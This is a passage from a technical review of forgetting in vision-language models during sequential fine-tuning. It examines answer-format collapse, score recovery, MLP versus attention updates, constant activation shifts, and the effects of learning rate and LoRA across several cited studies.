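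Scores on the trained tasks can swing just as widely. With attention tuning, LLaVA-NeXT counted 60.5% of the test pictures correctly after the counting stage, 9.9% after the text stage and 54.7% after the clock stage. The counting score therefore appears to have dropped by 50.6 points if measured before the clock stage, but by only 5.8 if measured after it. The score may have recovered during clock training because clock times, like counts, are written in digits.

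Evidence is mixed on whether task order affects methods that divide new learning among several "expert" modules. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) trained one such method on 34 datasets in three orders and found that the order barely affected performance. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared an expert-based method with another method over four orders of ten question types. The expert-based method's final accuracy varied noticeably with the order and was lower than the other method's in every order.

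### Why a score of zero points to the answer format

After the counting stage, Qwen2.5-VL with its whole language model tuned scored 0.0 on five multiple-choice tests, which is far below chance. Choosing letters at random would get about 181 of the 5,794 bird pictures right, but a score that rounds to 0.0 means the model got at most two right.

Losing knowledge lowers a model's multiple-choice score towards chance. A model scores far below chance only if the scoring program rejects its answers or if it consistently avoids the correct option, which it can't do without some knowledge of which option is correct. Rejected answers are the much more likely explanation after training on a task that requires only numbers as answers.

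The argument is limited because a model that had lost both the format and the knowledge would also score zero. On open questions, such as those about documents, guessing scores almost nothing, so a zero could mean either kind of loss.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with rewritten answer styles provide more direct evidence. They fully tuned LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks, starting with ScienceQA, and its final ScienceQA score was 2.95%, again far below chance. With the rewritten examples, the final score was 74.50%.

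When this drift is milder, the answers remain usable. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a model trained on captions that mention writing began to describe writing on objects that had none. Training on short-answer questions then made its captions shorter. The captions otherwise stayed roughly correct.

### Skills that return without being retrained

The bird scores of the fully tuned Qwen2.5-VL are the clearest evidence that a model can retain knowledge after its score collapses. The original model named 81.4% of the birds correctly. The score rose to 93.5% after bird training, fell to 0.2% after counting, and then rose to 12.1% after pathology and 92.6% after text reading. Pathology slides and text in photographs don't teach bird species, and the final score is 11 points above the original, so even what the model learned in bird training must have survived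 while its score was near zero.

Document reading recovered similarly. With MLP tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's document score fell from 82.0 to 3.0 during the counting stage and rose to 89.3 after the pathology stage, which involves no documents. Recoveries this large show that tuning had not erased most of the knowledge behind these scores. Some later gains could still be new learning, since training on text in photographs may well improve document reading.

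After the pathology stage, the fully tuned Qwen2.5-VL scored 24.6 on SeedBench, about what guessing among four options would give. One stage later, it scored 68.9. Someone who tested the model only after the pathology stage might wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the material.

Zhu and colleagues attribute recovery to the more varied answers in the pathology task, which shift the model's outputs away from numbers, and number-token bias, the average probability of the likeliest number word or digit while the model writes ordinary captions, did fall as the held-out scores rose. But varied answers can't be necessary, because training on the bird task, where every answer is a single letter, also reversed the losses from counting. Four of the eight held-out benchmarks also require lettered answers, so bird training may simply have restored that format.

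The results of the bird stage on Qwen2.5-VL support this interpretation. Tuning the whole language model on birds lowered the document score from 94.4 to 49.6 and the chart score from 83.2 to 41.9, while MMStar and SeedBench fell by less than 3 points and ScienceQA rose slightly. So the held-out average partly reflects how well the latest task's answer format matches the benchmarks' formats.

Palit and colleagues propose a mechanism for temporary losses of this kind, based on a small model that stores facts. Each fact $i$ has a key vector, which represents its subject:

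$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the component $\mu$, each has its own component $e_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much they have in common. During training on new facts, the internal vector $h_a$ of an old fact moves at approximately the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average, over the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to their internal vectors. If the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, the individual gradients point in similar directions. Every old fact then shifts the same way, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so they remain stored even though the model now gives wrong answers. If the new answers are spread across the vocabulary, the gradients largely cancel, and the old facts erode slowly.

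In the model trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. Counting fits the conditions for a collapse because its answers are all numbers. However, recovery in the VLM runs came with the next task, whereas in Palit and colleagues' experiment the old facts began to return while training on the same new facts continued. This happened because normalization makes a large common shift harmful to the new facts once the model has learned them.

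### A collapse with the language model frozen

One result fits less well with the idea that forgetting comes from changes to the language model's output. Tuning only LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder and projector lowered the held-out average from 59.8 to 2.3 over the first two stages, but the average then rose to 44.7 after the pathology stage and 55.0 after the text-reading stage. The language model was frozen throughout, so none of its knowledge could have been erased, and its answers to questions without images would not have changed.

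After the counting task, this model scored 0.0 on ScienceQA and 6.0 on SeedBench, both below chance. Altered image vectors can therefore stop a model from giving usable answers even when none of the language model's weights change. The vectors may have led the model to give the wrong kind of answer, or they may have become so unfamiliar that it could get little information from them, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

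The recovery is also harder to interpret than that of the Qwen2.5-VL bird scores. Every image passes through the encoder and projector, so later training on new images could have rebuilt their link to the language model. But the AI2D score rose from 5.8 to 57.1 during training on 19,654 pathology examples. That training could hardly teach an encoder to interpret diagrams from scratch, so most of the encoder's knowledge had probably survived. Bird accuracy, however, recovered only to 22.1%, compared with 32.6% originally.

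### What does not come back

After training on counting, the fully tuned LLaVA-OneVision never regained its original held-out average. Its best later score, 74.1, was 2.3 points below the original, with the largest gaps on documents (82.9 against 87.1) and infographics (61.9 against 65.9). Zhu and colleagues suggest that pathology training introduces smaller output shifts of its own, but they haven't measured them. Counting accuracy also fell at every later stage, from 73.0% to 59.4%. With attention tuning, it fell only from 67.8% to 66.3%.

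A loss that persists during training can still be reversible. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* tested this with a small text-only model that had learned to answer questions about invented people. When the model was trained on questions about new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, then recovered only to about 20%. The researchers took the model from step 150 and from the end of this training, briefly retrained each version on half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. The versions scored nearly 100% and 96% respectively, although the retraining included no answers about the people in the test.

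Zhu and colleagues didn't run a test like this, so the missing 2.3 points could reflect hidden knowledge, erased knowledge or a mixture. The same goes for the 8.6 points lost in the clock stage, which came last in the default order. Rewriting the answer styles doesn't always show which it is, either. Chen and colleagues' fully tuned model scored 0.00 on locating objects with bounding boxes at the end of the sequence, with or without the rewriting.

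### Clock reading learned alone and learned fifth

Earlier training can also reduce what a model learns from a new task. The original LLaVA-OneVision read 1.1% of clocks correctly. Its accuracy after clock training depended on whether clocks were its only task or the fifth:

| Weights updated | Clocks learned alone | Clocks learned fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 80.9 | 46.9 |
| Whole language model | 73.7 | 71.8 |
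| MLP blocks | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Attention projections | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| Vision encoder | 13.8 | 26.3 |

Full tuning gave the best result on the clock task when the model trained on that task alone, but its accuracy was 34 points lower when the task came fifth in the sequence. The other recipes that update language-model weights lost less than 5 points, and encoder tuning did better on clocks late in the sequence than alone. Full tuning's scores on counting, pathology and text were about as high in sequence as when it learned each task alone, so it had not become worse at learning in general.

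It is unclear why updating the vision side along with the language model helped when the clock task was trained alone but hurt when it came fifth. Changes to the encoder during the earlier stages may have interfered with learning it. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar gap when the clock task came fifth, scoring 33.1% with full tuning and 60.9% with only the language model tuned, so a single unlucky run is a less likely explanation. Qwen2.5-VL showed no such gap, scoring 60.8% with full tuning and 58.5% with only the language model tuned.

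## Why attention and MLP updates differ: measurements inside the model

Zhu and colleagues offer one hypothesis for both the small loss of old abilities under attention tuning and the recoveries between stages. A model can lower its training loss on a narrow task by using the image better, by learning new concepts, or by taking the shortcut of making the task's typical answers more likely whatever the question. They suspect that full fine-tuning partly takes this shortcut, and that MLP updates make it easy. In their account, attention selects and combines information from the context, while MLP blocks act as memories. The gate and up matrices detect a pattern, and the down matrix writes a vector that makes certain next tokens more likely. Training these blocks on counting would then make numbers more likely everywhere, including in captions.

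They say they came to this idea after seeing the results it explains. They then derived two predictions from it. Numbers should become more likely in captions as counting training proceeds, in step with the held-out losses, and freezing the down matrix should reduce both effects. The general idea is older, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists text-only work from 2024 that concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces but leaves its abilities intact.

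### What earlier work established about the two blocks

The memory account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their model's feed-forward blocks have two matrices instead of three, and the output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each "key" $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, and each "value" $v_i$ is a row of the second. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the block adds $v_i$ only when the input resembles $k_i$. In the gated blocks of newer models, the values are the rows of the down matrix, and the gate and up matrices together set each value's weight.

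Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer text model with 247 million parameters. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 13, for example, responded to passages ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find its top-scoring token, then compared that token with the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upward the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still had no clear link to the next word. Blocks also combine hundreds of memories. In at least 68% of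 the examples, the block's top-scoring token differed from that of every individual memory in it. The study supports the view that upper MLP blocks push predictions towards particular words, but it did not involve fine-tuning, and LLaVA-OneVision is more than 30 times larger than the model it examined.

For attention, Zhu and colleagues draw on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block, as moving information from one position to another. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head writes at the destination.

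This framework supports only half of the contrast that the hypothesis requires. Attention does move information, but both kinds of block write to the same running vector. In small models without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues found that a single attention head could raise or lower the probabilities of particular next tokens. They reported much less success in understanding MLP blocks.

### Number-token bias

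To test the first prediction, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly a model leans towards numbers while it writes ordinary captions:

$$\mathrm{NTB} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{I \in B} \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \max_{v \in C}\, p(v \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, I)$$

$B$ is a fixed set of 100 images, and $\hat{y}$ is the caption that the model writes for image $I$, choosing the most likely token at each step. $C$ is a list of 38 number tokens, such as "2", "two" and "Twenty". At each position $j$ in the caption, the formula takes the probability of the most likely token in $C$, given the caption so far. It then averages these probabilities over the caption, and then over the images.

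Here is an invented caption of five tokens, before and after training on counting:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption before | A | pair | of | knitted | boots | |
| Likeliest number token | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Caption after | There | are | 2 | knitted | boots | |
| Likeliest number token | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

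The bias rises from 0.02 to 0.21, and the third position alone contributes 0.17. But almost any language model gives a number a high probability after "There are". If the tuned model had to continue from "A pair of" instead, and its number probabilities were 0.10, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the average would be only 0.036. The measure therefore mixes a preference for numbers with a change in how the model begins its sentences. Zhu and colleagues say the counting answers begin with "There are" and then give the number, so training probably taught the whole sentence pattern along with the digits.

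The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision on counting alone and measured the bias at several points during training. The bias rose sharply when they tuned the whole language model or the full MLP blocks. It stayed near its original level when they tuned attention, even though counting accuracy improved. It also changed little when they tuned the MLP blocks with a distillation penalty on changes to the output.

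Across all checkpoints and recipes, the Spearman correlation between the bias and the average held-out score was −0.84. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that a checkpoint with a higher bias always had a lower held-out score. The association is close, but the checkpoints are not independent, because successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other. In the runs with the most forgetting, the bias rises and the scores fall as training goes on, so any measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point could produce a similar correlation. Comparing recipes at the same training step, or repeated runs of one recipe, would be a stricter test.

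In a second experiment, which partly addresses this problem, Zhu and colleagues tracked the bias through the bird, counting and pathology stages. When they tuned the whole language model or the MLP blocks, the bias rose sharply during the counting stage as the held-out average dropped, then fell during the pathology stage as the average recovered. Since the bias fell while training continued, training time alone can't explain the association. But the pathology data could still have reduced the bias and restored the held-out scores through separate changes. Zhu and colleagues did not publish the same measurement for the clock stage, which also caused large losses.

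As on Qwen2.5-VL, a preference for numbers cannot fully explain the losses in the counting stage, because they were too uneven. When the whole language model was tuned, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on pathology questions fell from 35.2% to 4.4%, and its score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 67.5 to 46.4. Its SeedBench score fell only from 72.7 to 72.3. The effect of tuning must have depended strongly on the kind of question, which an average over 100 captions cannot show.

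### Measuring the shift layer by layer

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that carry the shift. They ran the original and tuned models on the same images and the same reference captions, so differences in what the models would have written did not affect the comparison. For each layer $l$ and caption token $j$, they took the change in the MLP block's output and multiplied it by the output matrix $U$ to express it as a change in token scores:

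$$\Delta z^{(l)}_{\mathrm{MLP}}(j) = U^\top\!\left(f^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(j) - f^{(l)}_{\text{base}}(j)\right)$$

They did the same for attention, using $a^{(l)}$ in place of $f^{(l)}$, and then averaged the sizes of these changes over tokens.

The shift from the MLP blocks was larger than the shift from attention, often more than twice as large in the later layers. The last four or five of the 28 layers accounted for most of the shift, and the final two contributed the most. In runs with heavy forgetting, the shift grew throughout training. Freezing the down matrix made the contributions from the later MLP blocks much smaller.

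These measurements fit the hypothesis, but they don't show which trained weights caused the shift, because a block's output can change when either its weights or its input changes. The MLP contribution exceeded the attention contribution in every recipe, including attention tuning, where the MLP weights were frozen. In that run, the changes in MLP output must have started in the attention blocks.

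The concentration in late layers is also ambiguous. The calculation counts only what each layer adds directly to the token scores. If an early layer changes the running vector and a later MLP block responds to that change, the calculation attributes the resulting change in scores to the later block.

The size of a score change is also an imperfect measure of its effect on the answer. Raising all 152,128 token scores by one would be a change of size 390 but would leave every probability the same. A large change could also be spread over thousands of irrelevant tokens or be cancelled by a change in another layer.

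### Freezing the down matrix or some of the layers

Interventions are better evidence about causes. The figures below are Zhu and colleagues' averages, in percentage points, over three task orders on LLaVA-OneVision. The weight counts exclude the token embeddings and the output matrix.

| Weights updated | Number of weights (billions) | Target learning | Held-out forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | 0.02 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
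| Vision encoder | 0.4 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.46 | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| All attention projections | 0.82 | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Gate and up matrices | 3.8 | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| MLP blocks | 5.7 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Whole language model | 6.5 | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Whole model | 6.9 | +29.9 | −27.4 |

Freezing the down matrix cut the MLP blocks' held-out loss from 15.7 to 2.1 points and reduced target learning by only 0.6 points. This result matched the second prediction. The benefit was smaller on the other two models, where freezing it removed roughly half of the loss.

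In another run, Zhu and colleagues trained the attention projections and the gate and up matrices, leaving the down matrix as the only large frozen matrix in each layer. Although this recipe trains 4.6 billion weights, it had only a small effect on held-out scores in the default order. Tuning the whole language model in that order lowered them by 9.5 points. So on LLaVA-OneVision, most of the damage appears only when the down matrices can change too.

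They then split the language model by depth, again in the default order. One run tuned only the last five layers (about 1.2 billion weights), and another tuned only the first 23 (about 5.4 billion). Tuning the last five taught the model little and caused little forgetting. Tuning the first 23 taught it about as much as tuning all 28, and the sharp drop after counting was much smaller. They published these results as curves, without a table of scores.

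Zhu and colleagues read the experiment as direct confirmation that limiting output shift limits forgetting. The run that trained only the first 23 layers supports this reading, since it froze the layers that carried most of the measured shift and much of the forgetting disappeared. The run that trained only the last five layers is harder to explain, because it produced little skill and also little bias. If the shortcut consisted only of late layers writing numbers into the output, that run should have produced plenty of bias. Large losses seem to require changes in early and late layers together, perhaps because the late layers amplify a signal that the early layers learn to produce. A run that froze only the down matrices of the last five layers would test this more directly.

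### Why writing to the output is an incomplete explanation

Training a matrix that writes to the running vector does not necessarily cause noticeable forgetting. The attention output matrix $W_O$ also writes to this vector, but training it along with the query, key and value matrices, instead of those three alone, lowered the held-out result by only 0.8 points, from +0.2 to −0.6. It also raised target learning by 10 points and, in the default order, clock accuracy from 32.2% to 52.6%. Size may explain some of the difference between $W_O$ and the down matrix, since $W_O$ has 12.8 million weights per layer and the down matrix has 67.9 million.

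Even with its down matrices frozen, a model could still learn to push every caption towards digits. The MLP block's output is a weighted sum of the down matrix's 18,944 rows, each containing 3,584 numbers. Because there are over five times as many rows as dimensions, some combination of rows can produce any output vector unless the matrix is degenerate, which is very unlikely after ordinary training. The gate and up matrices set the weights, which can be positive or negative.

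What freezing changes is the route that training takes. Let $m$ be the vector of 18,944 weights on a counting example, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. One step of plain gradient descent on the down matrix changes the block's output on some other input, whose weights are $m'$, by

$$\Delta f' = -\eta\,(m' \cdot m)\, g$$

If a caption activates many of the same units as a counting question, a training step on that question also pushes the caption's output in the same direction as the counting answer. Over many counting examples, these pushes partly add up, like the common shift in Palit and colleagues' model of stored facts.

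With the down matrix frozen, a step on the up matrix instead gives

$$\Delta f' = -\eta\,(x' \cdot x)\,\big[(g W_{\text{down}}^\top) \odot s \odot s'\big]\, W_{\text{down}}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the block's inputs and $s$ and $s'$ are the outputs of its gate on the two examples. This step also affects captions, but only by changing how strongly the model uses rows that already exist, and only for units whose gates are active in both cases. The formulas don't establish which of the two side effects is larger. And a step on $W_O$ has the same form as a step on the down matrix, with the mixed value vectors in place of $m$. Its small cost might mean that those vectors overlap less between counting questions and captions, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

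### Does the number of trained weights explain the losses?

A simpler explanation is that training more weights causes more forgetting. Over the eight recipes in the table, the rank correlation between the number of trained weights and the held-out loss is 0.74. That is not far below the 0.84 for number-token bias, so a high pooled correlation is weak evidence for either explanation.

The number of weights tuned doesn't generally predict how much a model forgets, though. Tuning the vision encoder's 0.4 billion weights lowered scores on old tasks by 10.8 points, while tuning the 3.8 billion in the gate and up matrices lowered them by 2.1, even though the encoder trained at a lower learning rate. Tuning the vision side also caused more forgetting than gate-and-up tuning on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL.

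The rival explanation, that forgetting depends on the number of weights trained, is harder to dismiss within the language model. There, among the five recipes, those that train more weights also forget more. But the losses are far from proportional, since full MLP tuning trains 1.5 times as many weights as gate-and-up tuning and loses more than seven times as much. The run on the first 23 layers also trained nearly as many weights as full MLP tuning, yet avoided most of the drop after counting. Training only the down matrices, which have 1.9 billion weights, would separate the two explanations much better. That run should forget less than gate-and-up tuning if the number of weights is what matters, and more if the output-shift hypothesis is correct.

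### The same matrices in text-only models

Text-only studies that tuned some of these matrices separately disagree about what the matrices do. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a language model on facts it didn't know. Training only the gate and up matrices taught it 24.2% of the new facts, and training only the down matrices taught it 8.6%. Updating only attention reduced forgetting, but the paper attributes this to the model learning fewer new facts, regardless of which weights were frozen.

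This explanation could account for part of the advantage of attention tuning in the VLM experiments, since attention tuning learned about 7 points less than tuning the whole language model, but not for the advantage of gate-and-up tuning, which learned almost as much as full MLP tuning and forgot far less. Memorizing facts may also differ from learning to count or read clocks, where the information needed is in the picture.

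*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) also recommends freezing the down matrix. It suggests that earlier knowledge is stored there, so changing the matrix would erase that knowledge, whereas Zhu and colleagues think the change mainly biases the answers. Freezing the matrix would protect the model under either explanation, so the success of gate-and-up tuning isn't evidence for one over the other. The recoveries between stages, however, are evidence against wholesale erasure.

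Attention updates can cause considerable forgetting in other settings. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) fine-tuned a text-only 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the MLP blocks and 90% of the attention heads frozen. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.2 to 67.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 56.3, so restricting the update helped a lot. Still, the loss of nearly 7 points is much larger than any loss from attention tuning on LLaVA-OneVision.

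*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions degraded groups of attention heads that work together. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted these groups more than reinforcement learning did and caused more forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs did not fully predict the forgetting. The paper presents the link between disruption and forgetting as an association in one setting. If it holds more widely, some forgetting involves damage to how a model selects information, and measuring the shift in outputs would miss part of it.

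### Constant biases after narrow training

Number-token bias covers 38 tokens and one task. Two later studies looked for a more general effect, a change in a model's internal vectors that is the same for every input.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly tuned text models with their originals. They ran both versions on random web text and averaged the difference between their internal vectors over the first few tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the training data, the average difference revealed the training topic. When they added this difference to a tuned model's vectors during ordinary chat, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote recipes.

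They then tested whether this difference affects performance. During a run of the tuned model, they replaced the part of each vector that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value:

$$\tilde{h} = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h_{\text{tuned}}, \quad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. On unrelated text, two of the models improved, and the third got slightly worse, by about as much as in a control that replaced a different direction. In the two that improved, a constant shift had therefore helped with the narrow task and hurt performance on unrelated text, much as the output-shift hypothesis would predict. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the shift.

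Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, applied the method to VLMs. They compared the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with versions that other researchers had tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images. They wrote the change in an internal vector for an image $x$ as

$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \mu + \nu(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every image and $\nu(x)$ averages to zero. To isolate $\mu$, they fed the models shuffled, blank and pure-noise images. The average size of the change, on a normalized scale, was 0.265 with the correct images, 0.285 with blank ones and 0.282 with noise, so most of it did not depend on what the picture showed. It was strongest in the late layers and at the start of the answer.

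The biomedical version had lost much of its general ability, and its MMStar score had fallen from 55.0 to 34.7. Zeng and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the constant shift from eight layers while the model answered. Subtracting 0.6 of the shift raised the score to 45.7, recovering 54% of the loss without changing any weights. The same procedure recovered 77% of the loss on RealWorldQA. Subtracting more did harm, and the MMStar score was 3.0 when they subtracted 1.2 times the shift.

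This is the most direct evidence that a constant shift can cause much of a VLM's measured forgetting, because removing the shift restored the scores. The control results were mixed. Subtracting the shift from the wrong domain always made the model worse, as expected, but one random direction raised the score to 46.7, slightly above the best result with the real shift. The average score over three random directions at that strength was 38.6, with a large spread. Zeng and colleagues point out that none of the random directions reproduced the rise at 0.6 followed by a collapse.

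The size of the shift also says little about how much a model has forgotten:

| Tuning domain | Largest normalized shift | MMStar score (55.0 before tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 0.452 | 34.7 |
| Food | 0.586 | 52.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.463 | 54.2 |

The food model had the largest shift but lost only 2.5 points, while the biomedical model had the smallest shift and lost 20.3. Zeng and colleagues also trained their own LoRA model on biomedical data, and it scored 55.5 on MMStar despite having a constant shift. A shift can evidently do little harm, so its direction, or how later layers respond to it, must matter more than its size.

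The models' architecture may also matter. Subtracting the shift recovered 46% of the loss in a biomedical version of LLaVA-NeXT but only 2% in a biomedical version of Llama 3.2 Vision. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models take in images. LLaVA-NeXT, like the Qwen models, puts image vectors into the same sequence as the text, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision brings them in through separate attention layers.

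Their results also complicate the link between the constant shift and particular output words. They identified the tuning domain in all 12 cases by comparing the shift vectors themselves, but in none by looking at which tokens the shift made more likely. Counting may be unusually easy to detect this second way, because its answers come from a short list of tokens.

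## Learning rate and training data as rival explanations

The explanations so far concern which weights change. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus more on how training changes them. They argue that forgetting comes mostly from overly large weight updates and overly narrow training data, and that "catastrophic forgetting is largely not a problem" once engineers correct both. If they are right, the heavy losses from tuning a whole language model may come as much from the training settings as from the choice of weights.

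### Familiar and new images, familiar and new questions

Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by object. Each training question asked for the object's class and offered four options. To make the wrong options plausible, the researchers drew three at random from the five wrong classes that best matched the photograph according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. One pass through the data took about 80,000 steps of 16 examples each.

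They then tested the model on every combination of familiar and new images with familiar and new questions:

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (name the class) | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars and the varied objects of Caltech101 |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the object in an ImageNet photograph | MMMU and VMCBench, two broad multiple-choice benchmarks |

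All of these tests are multiple choice, and the prompts specify a single-letter answer, as in training. A change in answer format can therefore explain little of any loss, which makes the scores easier to interpret than an average over benchmarks with different answer formats. For the same reason, the tests can't detect the kind of damage seen in Zhu and colleagues' runs, where models trained on counting stopped answering with letters.

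### Learning rates ten times smaller

Before training, the model answered 80.11% of the ImageNet questions correctly and averaged 61.82% on new questions about new images. Li and colleagues tuned one component at a time. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Weights updated | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy after training (%) | Change on new questions, new images | Change on new questions, familiar images (probably mislabeled) |
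|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −33.64 | −16.56 |
| Language model | $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | −1.51 | +1.06 |
| Language model, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | −2.97 | +0.46 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −2.76 | −9.90 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | +0.49 | −1.36 |
| Projector | $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.26 | −0.64 |
| Projector | $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.05 | +0.26 |

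Cutting the language model's learning rate by a factor of ten lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.19 points but prevented about 95% of the performance loss on new questions about new images. Both runs fine-tuned the same weights, so this is strong evidence that the learning rate alone can determine whether a model forgets heavily.

The loss at the higher rate also looks different from the losses after counting. The model still scored 28.18%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, whereas several models trained on counting scored zero. ImageNet training rewards lettered answers, so the model probably still gave letters but no longer chose them well. A drift towards the wrong answer format therefore can't easily explain the 34-point loss. The model may have lost knowledge or stopped using the question.

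LoRA at rank 8 also kept the loss small. Its learning rate isn't comparable with the others because it applies only to the two thin matrices. LoRA doesn't protect every earlier behavior, however. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on text-only models, cites an experiment in which LoRA training on adversarial data removed the safety guardrails of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

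The low learning rate also worked on other models and subjects. With the language model tuned at $10^{-6}$, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gained 9.5 points on ImageNet and 0.05 on new questions about new images. LLaVA-1.5 gained 25.9 points on ImageNet but lost 3.7 on the new questions, where it had started at only 41.45. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to identify blood cells under a microscope, its accuracy on that task rose from 18.15% to 84.34%, and it lost 0.6 points on other tasks. When it was trained to recognize surgical instruments, its accuracy rose from 25.61% to 51.33%, and it lost 0.3 points on other tasks.

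These tasks all used lettered answers. Li and colleagues came closest to testing a change of format with a run on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions that require written answers. After 80,000 steps, the model's scores had fallen by 3.4 points on MMMU and 1.0 point on VMCBench. That is reassuring, but PathVQA was also one of the less damaging tasks for Zhu and colleagues. Li and colleagues ran no such test with counting or clock reading, which did the most damage.

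### Why smaller steps might help

*Replay-free Sequential Fine-tuning of Medical VLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the effect through the shape of the loss. Changing the weights hardly affects an old task in some directions, but even a small change does a lot of damage in directions where the loss curves steeply. The researchers suggest that a low learning rate makes training less likely to stray far in the steep directions, while LoRA confines the update to a small set of directions from the start.

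A standard approximation makes the argument more precise. Suppose the weights sit near a minimum of the old task's loss and training changes them by $\delta$. Then

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx g^\top \delta$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the old task's loss and $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss. A change one tenth as large does one hundredth of the damage to the old task but still brings one tenth of the improvement on the new one. Several modest changes in useful directions can therefore be a better bargain than one large change.

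However, the approximation concerns the total change in the weights, so ten small steps in the same direction do as much damage as one step ten times as long. A low learning rate therefore helps only if training ends at different weights. That could happen because the model learns the task before its weights have moved far, or because large steps also move the weights back and forth in directions that don't help with the new task. Li and colleagues measured neither the curvature nor the distance that the weights moved, so their explanation of the scores is plausible but unconfirmed.

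They also conclude that learning new skills doesn't trade off against preserving old ones, which may be too general. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes Qwen2.5-VL models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. How much the models forgot under supervised fine-tuning depended strongly on the learning rate, whereas reinforcement learning consistently caused little forgetting. But the high rates that caused severe forgetting in other domains also improved accuracy on the trained one, so lowering the rate to protect old skills would have meant giving up some of the new one.

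### New questions about familiar photographs

Li and colleagues report one exception to their reassuring results. It comes from ImageWikiQA, a test that pairs ImageNet photographs with questions requiring outside knowledge, such as where an animal lives or what a tool is for. In discussing this test, they say that tuning the language model at the low rate reduced accuracy by 10.40 points, from 53.35% to 42.95%. But their main table gives a gain of 1.06 points for what should be the same model and test.

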